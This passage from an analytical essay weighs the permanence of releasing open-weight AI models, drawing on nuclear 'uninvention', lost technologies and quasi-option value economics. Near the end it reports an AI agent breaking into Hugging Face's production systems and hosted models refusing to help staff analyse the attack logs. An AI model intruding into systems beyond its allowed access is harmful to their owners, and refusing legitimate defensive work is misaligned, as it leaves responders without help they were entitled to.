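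An earlier release can also have lasting benefits. If a clinic gets a useful diagnostic tool six months sooner, some patients who would have died will live. So the date of a release can matter even if the release is inevitable, though inevitability doesn't show which date is better. It does lower the stakes, because what depends on the date is the effect of having the capability some months earlier rather than all the capability's later consequences.

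### When every developer expects the others to publish

Suppose four developers can each build a certain model, and each publishes an open version every two years on average. Together they publish two a year, so the average wait is six months. If one of them drops out, the wait rises only to eight months, and that developer can truthfully say its restraint achieved little. If three drop out, the wait is two years. If all four do, no open version appears unless somebody else makes one.

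Each developer correctly predicts that the others will publish, but the others publish partly because they expect that developer to publish too. The spread that each calls inevitable therefore depends on their combined decisions.

There is some evidence that releases encourage other releases. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese companies published weights after DeepSeek released R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its commitment to closed models. Meta moved in the other direction. It argued for open models in 2024 and later shifted towards closed ones, then reportedly planned to open some of its new models eventually. The rate at which substitutes appear therefore depends partly on company strategy and government policy, and a developer that estimates this rate from the past should ask how much its own release would raise it. Others can also build on a published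 model and distil from it, which shortens the wait for the next one.

A single developer may still have no realistic way to influence the others, and if so, it is right to treat their releases as given when it judges the effects of its own. A government, or a group of companies able to reach an agreement, can't make the same assumption, because it can change what several developers do at once. Even when developers reason separately, a single overoptimistic one can publish what the others would have withheld, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

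### Available to everyone, usable by some

Many people who may download a model on its release date will not be able to use it that day. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a part of an AI system is *available* and whether it is *accessible*, meaning that people can use it in practice. The paper divides access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers the skill required, and the tools and interfaces that reduce the need for skill. Utility covers whether the model, once running, is useful to a particular person, for instance whether it works in their language.

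Their example of resourcing is the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download it, but in early 2025 running it on one's own machines took at least eight data-centre chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone cost about $200,000. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 18 such chips even after compression to 4 bits each, not counting the memory needed for computation. Most people who use such a model rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts it.

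Hosting can make an open model very cheap to use. AISI calculated from advertised prices that one long run on its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was the weakest of them at the task.

Closed models may be more accessible than open ones in other respects. Using a chat window takes no technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that a good interface can put either kind of model within reach of criminals who know little about computers. As more people gain access, more benefit, more can do harm, and misuse becomes harder to manage.

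The lags end on the day an open model becomes available, which is roughly when a state or a well-funded company can use it privately. A person who relies on a home computer may wait longer, but only until about a year after the frontier model came out, if Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware continues to hold. Someone willing to use a hosted service may wait only a few days, but the company hosting the model can see their requests and refuse them.

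The hardware a model needs also affects whether it can substitute for another model. A developer about to publish a model that runs on a laptop can't justify the release by pointing to an equally capable open model that needs a rack of data-centre chips. An intelligence agency can already run that open model, but a lone fraudster can't yet. Publishing the laptop model would barely change when the agency gets the capability, but the fraudster would get it perhaps some months earlier, as would a village school without an internet connection.

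## Whether a later generation could lose or retire a technology

A capability that has spread could still disappear later, because people forgot how to produce it or decided to give it up. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this could partly happen even to the atomic bomb, the most common example of something humanity supposedly cannot unlearn. They accepted that the physics will stay in the textbooks, but thought that much of the skill would die out if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations. Anyone who then wanted the weapons back would, in their view, have to reinvent them, even with the old diagrams.

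### Why a blueprint is not enough

Explicit knowledge can be put into words, diagrams or code, so people can store it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is harder to keep because people can't fully write it down. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. People pass on such skills in person, so a skill is lost when its last holders die unless they have trained someone. Relearning it later may be as hard as learning it was the first time.

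MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Its evidence begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The basic idea of the bomb was already clear in April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to new recruits. A year earlier, Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had guessed that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical. In one of the two designs, a shell of explosive had to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, and the staff had to learn to cast the shell without cracks or bubbles. They used more than 20,000 castings in 18 months of tests.

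MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines only approximated a real explosion, and that a newcomer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Many of the interviewees had a motive to stress their own judgement because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

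Attempts to copy the bomb are better evidence, because they don't rely on what designers say about themselves. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years, changed the design, and filled gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that these times don't show how long the design work alone would have taken, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium.

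An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. This suggests that published physics is enough for a plausible design. They did not have to build the weapon, so the experiment doesn't show how much skill it takes to cast the explosive and machine the metal.

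MacKenzie and Spinardi heavily qualify their conclusion. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage people to keep trying. Some of the skills would survive in nuclear power stations and in work with conventional explosives. A group content with a crude weapon might need much less skill than any national programme has used, and in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly. "Uninvention" in their sense is therefore a long and expensive delay. They think a delay could be enough, because intelligence agencies might notice an attempt to rebuild the weapons before it succeeded, especially if the builders also had to make fresh plutonium or enriched uranium.

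### What people have lost so far

In 2011 the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, tested that claim against the historical record in *Technically Lost* (2026). He distinguishes five kinds of loss, and a technology can undergo one without the others. The right-hand column below is inferred from his categories.

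| Kind of loss | What has gone | What this would mean for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Every original example | Nobody has a copy of the weights |
| Awareness | The memory that it ever existed | Nobody knows there was such a model |
| Design | The recipe or technique | Nobody knows how to train one like it |
| Meaning | The purpose of surviving objects, or the key to a script | Somebody has the file but can't work out how to run it |
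| Production base | The means to make something people still understand | The papers survive, but the chips or the engineers do not |

Two of his modern cases show how people can lose a technology while they are still interested in it. FOGBANK is a highly classified material used in American nuclear warheads. Its makers forgot how to produce it during the late 1980s, and engineers had to work out the process again in the early 2000s. NASA kept every design document for the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, but when engineers returned to it in 2013 they had to redesign almost all of it. The original builders had fitted each engine by hand, left many adjustments unrecorded, and been puzzled themselves by some of its behaviour. Suppliers had also stopped making many of the parts long ago.

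Maas ranks lost technologies by ten degrees of loss. "Memory mirages", which never existed, rank lowest, such as Archimedes' heat ray. Technologies that people have merely stopped making rank above these, followed by "withered" ones, which people understand in theory but could revive only after years of rebuilding skills or factories. Technologies that were lost completely and later recovered, such as Roman concrete, come next. Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon, ranks higher still because nobody is sure what was in it, though later weapons have surpassed it. Technologies that people have lost and never equalled rank near the top.

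His list of these names only the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music, though elsewhere in the essay he also gives Segato's technique for turning corpses to stone as an example. *We Rarely Lose Technology*, an earlier review of the commonly cited cases, also concludes that people seldom forget a technology, and that when they do, it is "kind of deliberate".

Any such list is biased, because nobody can count technologies that left no trace. Maas puts these in a separate category, marked with question marks. The list also doesn't show how often people lose a technology temporarily. The Royal Navy had adopted lemon juice against scurvy by 1799 but replaced it in 1860 with a substitute that didn't work, and the cure wasn't rediscovered until the early 1900s. Permanent loss is rare, but temporary loss still harmed the sailors who fell ill in the 1880s. Conversely, a later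 generation that wanted to be rid of a dangerous technology might benefit a good deal from losing it for 40 years.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Maas suggests that people are most likely to lose a complex modern technology, at least temporarily, if it is secret, was designed by trial and error without a full theory, depends on tacit skill or custom-made parts, or has been abandoned for some time. He draws these conditions from examples such as rocket engines and instant film. Applying them to AI requires inferences, some of which are more reliable than others.

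Published weights and papers are not secret, so they do not meet the first condition. Training methods that companies keep secret may meet it. If a company closed and its staff scattered, some of those methods could be lost.

AI development is more like the F-1's in its reliance on trial and error. Developers have no theory that predicts exactly what a new model will be able to do, so they run experiments and keep what works, much as the F-1's engineers did. But a training run is a computer program, so someone with the code, data and settings can run it again without knowing why each setting works, whereas nobody could rerun the hand-fitting of a rocket engine. However, far fewer people have those records than have the weights.

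The third condition applies differently to making a model and using one. Training at the largest scale probably takes a good deal of tacit skill, such as judging whether a run that is going badly will recover, but running a finished model takes very little. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give a computer program as an example of something much easier to copy than to write. Unlike a warhead, a capable model can also explain how to run it and help to write new software for running it if the original is lost. Whether it could pass on enough knowledge to train its own replacement is more speculative.

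The custom-made parts are the chips. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and only a few factories use them. Advanced chips therefore seem to fit what Maas calls fragile technology, which is widely used but would be hard to bring back if its supply chain broke. A war or an embargo that stopped production would first affect the training of new frontier models. Existing chips would keep working for years, and small models run on ordinary computers, so the stoppage might hardly affect someone with an old model on a laptop.

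The last condition, a long halt, does not hold today. Companies make money from AI and keep training new models. A halt would require a deliberate choice by later generations or a disaster. Tacit skill might then fade quite fast. Maas finds it striking that this can sometimes take little more than a decade after production lines close. American weapons designers noticed something similar during a pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted only three years. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

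### A hidden warhead and a hidden file

*Wasting Assets*, MacKenzie's 1997 essay in the London Review of Books, describes other ways technologies end. They become obsolete, or they lose the infrastructure that supports them, as a washing machine does when the electricity fails. Nuclear weapons are vulnerable to both. Sophisticated warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half in just over 12 years, so only about a third is left after 20. A modern warhead whose tritium has decayed too far may explode with less than 1% of its intended force. MacKenzie imagines an agreement that abolishes nuclear weapons over 20 years, and points out that a state that hid a few warheads and left them unattended for that long would find they no longer worked properly.

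A hidden copy of a model does not deteriorate in this way if its owner moves it to a new disk now and then. The inspectors' job gets easier with time in MacKenzie's case, because a cheat who waits loses his advantage, but time does not help inspectors who are looking for a file.

Neglect does destroy many digital files. Maas mentions a server failure at the social network MySpace that deleted more than 50 million files, and NASA's original tapes of the first Moon landing, which somebody probably recorded over during a tape shortage. Both losses happened because there were no copies elsewhere. An obscure model that a few hundred people downloaded could disappear the same way when its hosting site closes. A popular model is very unlikely to, and the models that later generations might most want to get rid of are unlikely to be obscure.

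### Giving something up without forgetting it

People can also decline to use a technology they know how to make. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that "crappy ideas don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned." Maas's earlier essay, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), collects cases in which governments and others delayed or dropped technologies that many people then thought inevitable. States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped work on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Treaties did end the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes.

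It is hard to know how much these cases prove, because a government may drop a weapon out of fear of the consequences, but also because it costs too much or a better one is already available. If death dust was simply inferior to the atomic bomb, giving it up was no great sacrifice. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. He also thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, since a weapon that nobody built leaves little evidence for historians. That seems right, but it doesn't show how often restraint meant giving up something valuable.

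Most of Maas's examples also differ from published AI because a government stopped its own programme, usually before the technology was in general use, and few others could have continued the work without that government. Maas doubts that AI has the features that helped past efforts to stop a technology, such as a long development period with nothing to sell, a single institution in control, or strong public aversion. A developer that has not yet released a model is in a position rather like that of those governments, but its successors will not be once the model has been released.

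South Africa is a closer parallel to retirement because it built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, says South Africa is close to a test case for disarmament, but no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed.

### What successors would have to keep up

Ritchie measures how irreversible a disarmament is by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. A state that takes its warheads apart but keeps the components could rearm more easily than one that also gives up the factories that made them. No disarmament is completely irreversible, and he thinks a state determined enough to ignore time, difficulty and cost could probably rebuild its weapons. Later generations can reduce both the capacity and the wish to rebuild.

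To maintain a weapons complex, governments have to keep funding it, training new staff, replacing ageing parts and persuading politicians that it is worthwhile. Ritchie, building on earlier studies of how technologies decline, divides what sustains the complex into materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. If a state stops maintaining these, the complex gradually deteriorates on its own and becomes harder to rebuild.

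Applying the same division to AI, again by inference, gives a rough programme for retiring an ability. A later generation would have to keep control of the materials, mainly by pressuring hosting companies and chip suppliers. It would have to stop training people in the relevant methods and wait for those who knew them to retire. Most people would have to regard the ability as unacceptable or pointless. And some institution would have to keep watching for decades after people had forgotten the original danger.

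But with open weights, the continuing work falls to those who want to retire the technology. A state has to work every year to keep a nuclear arsenal, and it can get a long way towards eliminating one by stopping that work. Keeping a model only requires storing it on a disk. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Inspectors can look for each of these, but someone who revives an old model that fits on a home computer needs none of them.

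A retired ability is much less likely to stay retired if many parties could bring it back. Suppose ten governments or companies could each do so, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The probability that none has done so after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With only two such holders, it is 37%. With ten holders who each have a 0.1% chance per year, it is 61%. Real holders would not act independently, since one that broke the agreement would tempt others to follow, while a strong shared norm would restrain them all. Even so, a retirement that depends on everyone's restraint is plausible for an ability that needs a giant data centre, but very implausible for one that thousands of people have at home.

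How long successors would have to keep this up depends on what they are waiting for. MacKenzie and Spinardi's two generations is a reasonable but untested guess at how long tacit skill would take to die out. But if successors are waiting for copies of a popular file to disappear, they could never safely stop. They might do better to wait until stronger defences have made the ability harmless.

A later generation that retires a technology could have trouble recovering it if they change their minds. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who warns that former nuclear powers may find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what they once knew.

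### How permanent each part is

The weights of a popular model are very close to permanent, even though most people will probably stop using them within a few years. Loss through neglect is quite possible for a model that few people ever downloaded.

The central idea of a published method will survive in papers, and so will the knowledge that it worked. The skill needed to use it at the largest scale could fade within a decade or two if people stopped practising it, and rebuilding that skill might take years. A later generation would then gain a delay and perhaps some warning, but only if it had managed to get everyone to stop at the same time.

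How long an ability lasts depends on the easiest remaining route to it. If the only route is to train and run an enormous model, the ability requires rare chips, skilled people and a great deal of money. Later generations could then retire it much as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought they might retire the bomb, though it would be just as difficult and uncertain. Once a widely copied model offers the same ability on ordinary hardware, the ability no longer depends on rare chips or skilled people. Later generations could still make it less useful through better defences, or rarer through law and custom, but they could not count on people forgetting it.

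## Why an irreversible choice can be a reason to wait

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be harmful. Economists worked out the implications of this asymmetry in 1974, using forests as examples. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas when nobody yet knows what they are worth undeveloped. In Sunstein's account, the authorities can keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the government can still clear the forest later if it waits, but it can't restore the old forest after clearing it.

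Both papers concluded that when better information about the forest's value is on its way, a planner who ignores this and compares the average result of felling now with that of never felling will choose to fell too often. The comparison leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now and deciding when the information arrives. Henry showed that the error affects even risk-neutral planners, who care only about average results, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on an aversion to risk.

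### The value of finding out first

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or a year from now. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 during the first year. After that, the model brings a further benefit of 50 if it is safe, or a loss of 150 if it is harmful. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safe, and will know for certain by the end of the year.

| Plan | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
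|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 50 | −150 | 10 |
| Wait, learn, release only if safe | 50 | 0 | 40 |

If the developer considers only the first two plans, it releases the model now, because 20 is more than 0, but waiting and learning yields 40.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Here that is 40 − 10 = 30. All of it comes from the harmful case, since learning the truth removes a 20% chance of losing 150. If the developer releases now, it gains the early benefit of 10 but gives up information worth 30, so the early benefit would have to exceed 30 to justify releasing now.

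The same calculation works with other numbers. Let *e* be the early benefit, *p* the chance that the model is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *G* the later gain if it is safe. Releasing now yields *e* + (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, while waiting and learning yields (1 − *p*)*G*. The difference is *e* − *pL*, so the developer should release now only if *e* is greater than *pL*. The later gain *G* doesn't affect the choice, because in this example waiting postpones that gain without reducing it. Even if a safe model were worth 5,000 instead of 50, the early benefit would still have to exceed 30. In practice, a more valuable model probably has a larger early benefit too, since people lose more by going without it for a year.

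The developer doesn't need to know the exact probability of harm. With an early benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 150, it should wait if that probability is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. If it ignored the possibility of learning, it would release the model at any probability below 30%, so between 7% and 30% it would release the model when it should wait.

Few people have tried to measure quasi-option value, and their results vary. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation. But uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was over 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

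### What has to happen during the wait

The example assumes that a year of waiting reveals the truth. Delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter points out. Learning about an AI model also requires somebody to test it or watch how people use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) addresses a similar problem for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open, but to learn how AI would work in its own organisation it has to run a limited trial, which costs money. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a trial in this sense, because until the last stage the company could still have withheld the weights.

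Tests are also imperfect. Suppose a year of testing would catch half of harmful models but wrongly flag a quarter of safe ones, and the developer publishes only if the test finds nothing wrong. Waiting then yields 0.75 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, compared with 10 for waiting without a test. The difference of 5 is the quasi-option value, which is too small to make up for the lost early benefit, so releasing now is still better. A year of private testing could also miss harms that appear only after other people modify the model.

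Waiting helps only if the choice is still open when the information comes. If a thief posts the weights in the sixth month, the test results can no longer prevent the spread. A rival may also publish something equivalent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) bases its model of release on the fact that withholding delays only those who have no other route to the capability.

Waiting helps only if someone then acts on what the developer learns. Suppose the test catches 60% of harmful models and never raises a false alarm, but the company's managers heed its warnings only half the time. Waiting then prevents 30% of the expected loss of 30, which is 9, and the developer does slightly better by releasing now. Because the two rates multiply, a fairly good test and fairly responsible managers can still be insufficient to justify a delay.

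Managers who aren't reckless may still ignore a warning if they have already committed to a plan. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Judge Breyer about government projects that begin before anyone has properly studied their environmental effects. Breyer worried that officials would be reluctant to tear down what they had already built, and thought courts should consider this when deciding whether to halt such a project. A company that has promised weights to customers and announced a release date is in a similar position. It can still cancel, but each month of preparation makes that less likely.

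A company also counts only the gains and losses that reach it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models each product release by an AI company as an option that the company uses when this best serves its interests. Major changes are harder to reverse than small fixes. But most of the harm from a published model may fall on other people. If the developer in the example received the whole early benefit but bore only a tenth of the loss, it would release now for any early benefit above 3, a threshold that is right for its own interests but too low once everyone's losses are counted.

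The person who waits may not be the person who decides later. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* analyses decisions over two periods and finds that precaution is more often the right choice when the same person decides in both periods and when research is good at reducing uncertainty. It also finds that an elected decision-maker takes precautions less often than would be best for society. If the next decision-maker has other aims, keeping the choice open may do harm. In Traeger's model the value of learning is never negative, but this is because the person who learns then makes the best choice.

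Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up a choice "precommitment value". His example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Someone who expects a future government to seize a closed model and use it against citizens might publish the weights now because no one could later undo the release. This argument for release depends on the forecast being right and on the open model protecting people from that government.

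Waiting can also help even if the developer learns nothing. Suppose defenders use the year to repair their systems, which reduces the possible loss from 150 to 50. The developer could then release the model at the end of the year and expect 40 − 10 = 30 instead of 20. Unlike the value of learning, this reason justifies a delay even if nobody would ever cancel the release, but it depends on whether defenders do the work.

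### When expected information favours less caution

The 1974 result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for such choices and for cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. But people often have to decide how much of something to do, and then the prospect of better information can be a reason for less caution today.

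Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a product, such as asbestos, that may turn out to be toxic and whose damage depends on total consumption over time. Expecting scientists to learn later how toxic it is has two opposite effects on how much people should consume now. People can cut back later if the news is bad, so they have less reason to consume less now. But they will also consume more later if the news is good, which makes their future exposure riskier as seen from today. Careful people respond to that added risk by consuming less now.

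Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists describe these with a utility function *v*, which gives a person's satisfaction from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much the person dislikes risk. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more the person saves when the future is risky. Gollier and colleagues prove that in their model the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

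In one widely used family of functions, *v*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. Risk aversion is then γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. People with a γ of 2 who expect scientific progress have a reason to consume more of the suspect product now. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions under which expected progress supports precaution "quite restrictive but plausible".

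Narain and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 1974 result, reply that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails them may still favour keeping options open. They think the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which occurs when people strongly prefer to consume the same amount in every period. It also gives a simpler condition for the effect to hold, namely that information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Gollier and Treich (2012) were not persuaded. In *Option Value and Precaution*, they accept that irreversibility favours flexibility, but still find that the general rule of keeping more options open under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh that of irreversibility.

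The dispute matters less for a single model than for policy as a whole. A developer either publishes a particular set of weights or does not, which is close to the choice between a forest and a road. A government deciding how capable open models in general may become, or how fast they may spread, faces a choice more like the one about the toxic product, especially if the harm builds up as more people gain the capability. Such a government can't assume that it should slow the spread in the meantime just because safety research is making progress.

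In *On the Precautionary Principle*, Godard (2026) looks back on this debate and recalls his warning that the earlier people consider a possible hazard, the more severe it can seem and the stricter their precautions become, simply because of how they assess it. This could easily happen with a new kind of model, since people know least about it. But ignorance alone does not create quasi-option value, which also requires that people will learn more and could then change course.

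### Lost flexibility and unique losses

Sunstein thinks people worry about irreversible harm for two different reasons. It reduces flexibility, which is the economists' concern, and it can destroy something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, neither money nor another species can replace it, and someone who thought otherwise would not understand why people value tigers. The species still isn't infinitely valuable, since people will spend only a limited amount to save it. He thinks the first concern fits climate change best and the second fits extinction.

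*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) bases a rule called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on the idea of flexibility. Under this rule, when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, which can mean giving up benefits as well as spending money. The developer in the example gives up the first year's benefit of 10 for information worth 30. Sunstein gives no formula for how much regulators should give up, because it depends on the details of each case. He also warns that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

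In most cases, the spread of AI fits the idea of lost flexibility better than the idea of destroying something unique, because publishing a model adds something to the world. It is more like introducing a foreign species that then spreads, which Traeger lists among irreversible changes, than like driving a native one to extinction. People lose the choice of who has the model before they know what they would want to choose.

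One way to tell the two concerns apart is to imagine that the developer already knew exactly what its model would do. The developer would learn nothing by waiting, so the quasi-option value would be zero, but a unique loss would be just as serious. If everyone knew that a model would help millions of people and cause a modest amount of fraud, few would object to its release just because it was permanent. People's concern about releasing untested models is therefore mostly about flexibility.

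Uniqueness matters more for some consequences of a release. Nothing can replace the people who die in an epidemic that a model helped someone start. Some people might also see unique value in a world where no individual can build a certain weapon, and one release could end that. But the uniqueness of a loss doesn't by itself mean that anyone should wait. It affects how people should think about the loss of 150 in the example, and whether a single number can represent that loss properly. Precautions can also cause unique losses, for instance if a patient dies because a developer withheld a tool that would have saved them.

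### Time passes either way

A developer that waits loses the first year's benefit for good, so someone could object that waiting is as irreversible as releasing. The calculation already includes this loss, because it omits the 10 from the value of waiting.

The argument for waiting depends on which choices remain at the end of the year, so it holds even if release isn't the only irreversible act. Traeger writes 0 for holding back and 1 for going ahead. Someone who chose 0 in the first period can choose 0 or 1 in the second, while someone who chose 1 is left with 1. A developer that waited can publish if it learns that the model is safe, though it can't recover the lost year, and can keep the model closed if it learns that the model is harmful. A developer that has already published can do much less if it learns the same things.

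Irreversibility is a matter of degree, so people can usually do something after a harmful release. Suppose they could prevent a third of the damage by taking the model off the main sites and strengthening their defences. The loss would fall from 150 to 100, and the early benefit needed to justify release would fall from 30 to 20. If they could prevent two-thirds of the damage, the benefit needed would be 10, and the developer would do equally well by waiting or releasing. Only the harm that later people could not avoid counts in favour of waiting, so better defences weaken the argument even if every copy of the model lasts forever.

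The objection is stronger when waiting also removes choices. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Climate policy has the same difficulty. Some people want to cut emissions early because the gases stay in the air for so long, while others want to wait because a country can't recover the money it spends on cutting them. Sunstein concludes that when both choices involve irreversible losses, people have to compare how large and how likely those losses are. Withholding a model also causes permanent losses, which a fuller version of the example would have to include.

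### Counting the option once

A correct calculation of expected value already includes option value, so adding it as a further benefit of caution would count it twice. The developer lists its plans, including the plan to wait and then decide, works out the average result of each and picks the best. The 40 for waiting and learning is the 10 from waiting without learning plus the quasi-option value of 30. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". In their view, someone who already plans this way has no reason to calculate it.

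Adding the quasi-option value again leads to mistakes. Suppose the early benefit is 45. Releasing now then yields 45 + 10 = 55, and waiting and learning still yields 40, so the developer should release. If the developer adds another 30 to the value of waiting because waiting "keeps options open", it will compare 55 with 70 and wait, losing 15 on average. The example also shows that a large quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay. The quasi-option value is still 30 here, but the early benefit is larger.

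Part of the confusion comes from economists using two definitions. The OECD chapter subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments, releasing now or never releasing, from the value of waiting. In the original example this gives 40 − 20 = 20, the net gain from waiting. Traeger's figure of 30 is the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait. Both figures are correct, but their decision rules differ. Under the OECD's definition, waiting is the best plan whenever the figure is above zero, while under Traeger's the developer still has to compare the value of waiting with what it would gain by releasing now.

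Another way to count permanence twice is through the estimate of harm. The loss of 150 should cover all the damage the model does over the years, including damage that continues because nobody can recall the model. If it does, adding a separate penalty for permanence counts that continuing damage again.

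## What withholding makes permanent

A developer can open a closed model later but can't then close it again. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open models. It suggests that a developer in doubt should withhold the model, because that keeps both choices available.

The rule is right about the file, but it doesn't account for what happens to people while the file stays closed. Patients die when the model might have helped them, criminals rob organisations that had no good defences, researchers put off experiments, and the few who have the capability get used to being the only ones with it. If the developer publishes the model later, people will still have lost the years they spent without it. How much this counts against withholding depends on which of these losses later generations could repair.

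### How far a later release undoes the delay

A developer that can open a closed model may never do so. Some delays do end. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 nearly nine months (264 days) after announcing it, according to Commey. But OpenAI then released no more open language models for about five years, until gpt-oss in August 2025. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a defence of openness, notes that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

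Companies have commercial reasons to keep a model closed. Commey lists subscription revenue, users' dependence, data about how people use the model, and control over products built on it. A company gets these benefits even if the restriction makes nobody safer, so it may withhold more than is good for society. It may instead publish too much, for instance to undercut a competitor's product.

Models become outdated so quickly that a developer who withholds one can't fully make up for the delay by releasing it later. People who download the old model get the same weights, but not the advantage those weights would have given them when they were new. The longer the developer waits, the less of that loss a release makes up for.

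### Deaths, defences and research

Deaths are irreversible in the strictest sense. But a hospital with a good internet connection can use a closed model through the developer's service. So the deaths that count against withholding the weights are those that a hosted service could not have prevented, such as those in clinics with no reliable connection.

Mozilla describes some uses that depend on having the model itself. Farmers in East Africa point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla's chief technology officer says none of these people could have rented what they use. A farmer who loses a harvest can't get it back, though she can usually plant again. A delay would mostly set the broadcaster back rather than do permanent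 harm, as long as the recordings survive. These projects use small, specialised models, so they lose nothing when a company withholds its largest new model. Withholding may prevent future projects like them, which are harder to count because nobody has started them.

Defenders can also suffer lasting harm from a delay. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems. Staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey warns against drawing broad conclusions from this incident. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, and the intruder was an internal OpenAI research model, so the incident does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented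 it.

A defender who loses hours to a refusal may suffer permanent damage, but companies can prevent such refusals without publishing anything. Commey proposes giving critical organisations a vetted model to run privately, or creating an emergency mode in which a provider lets identified responders bypass its ordinary safeguards.

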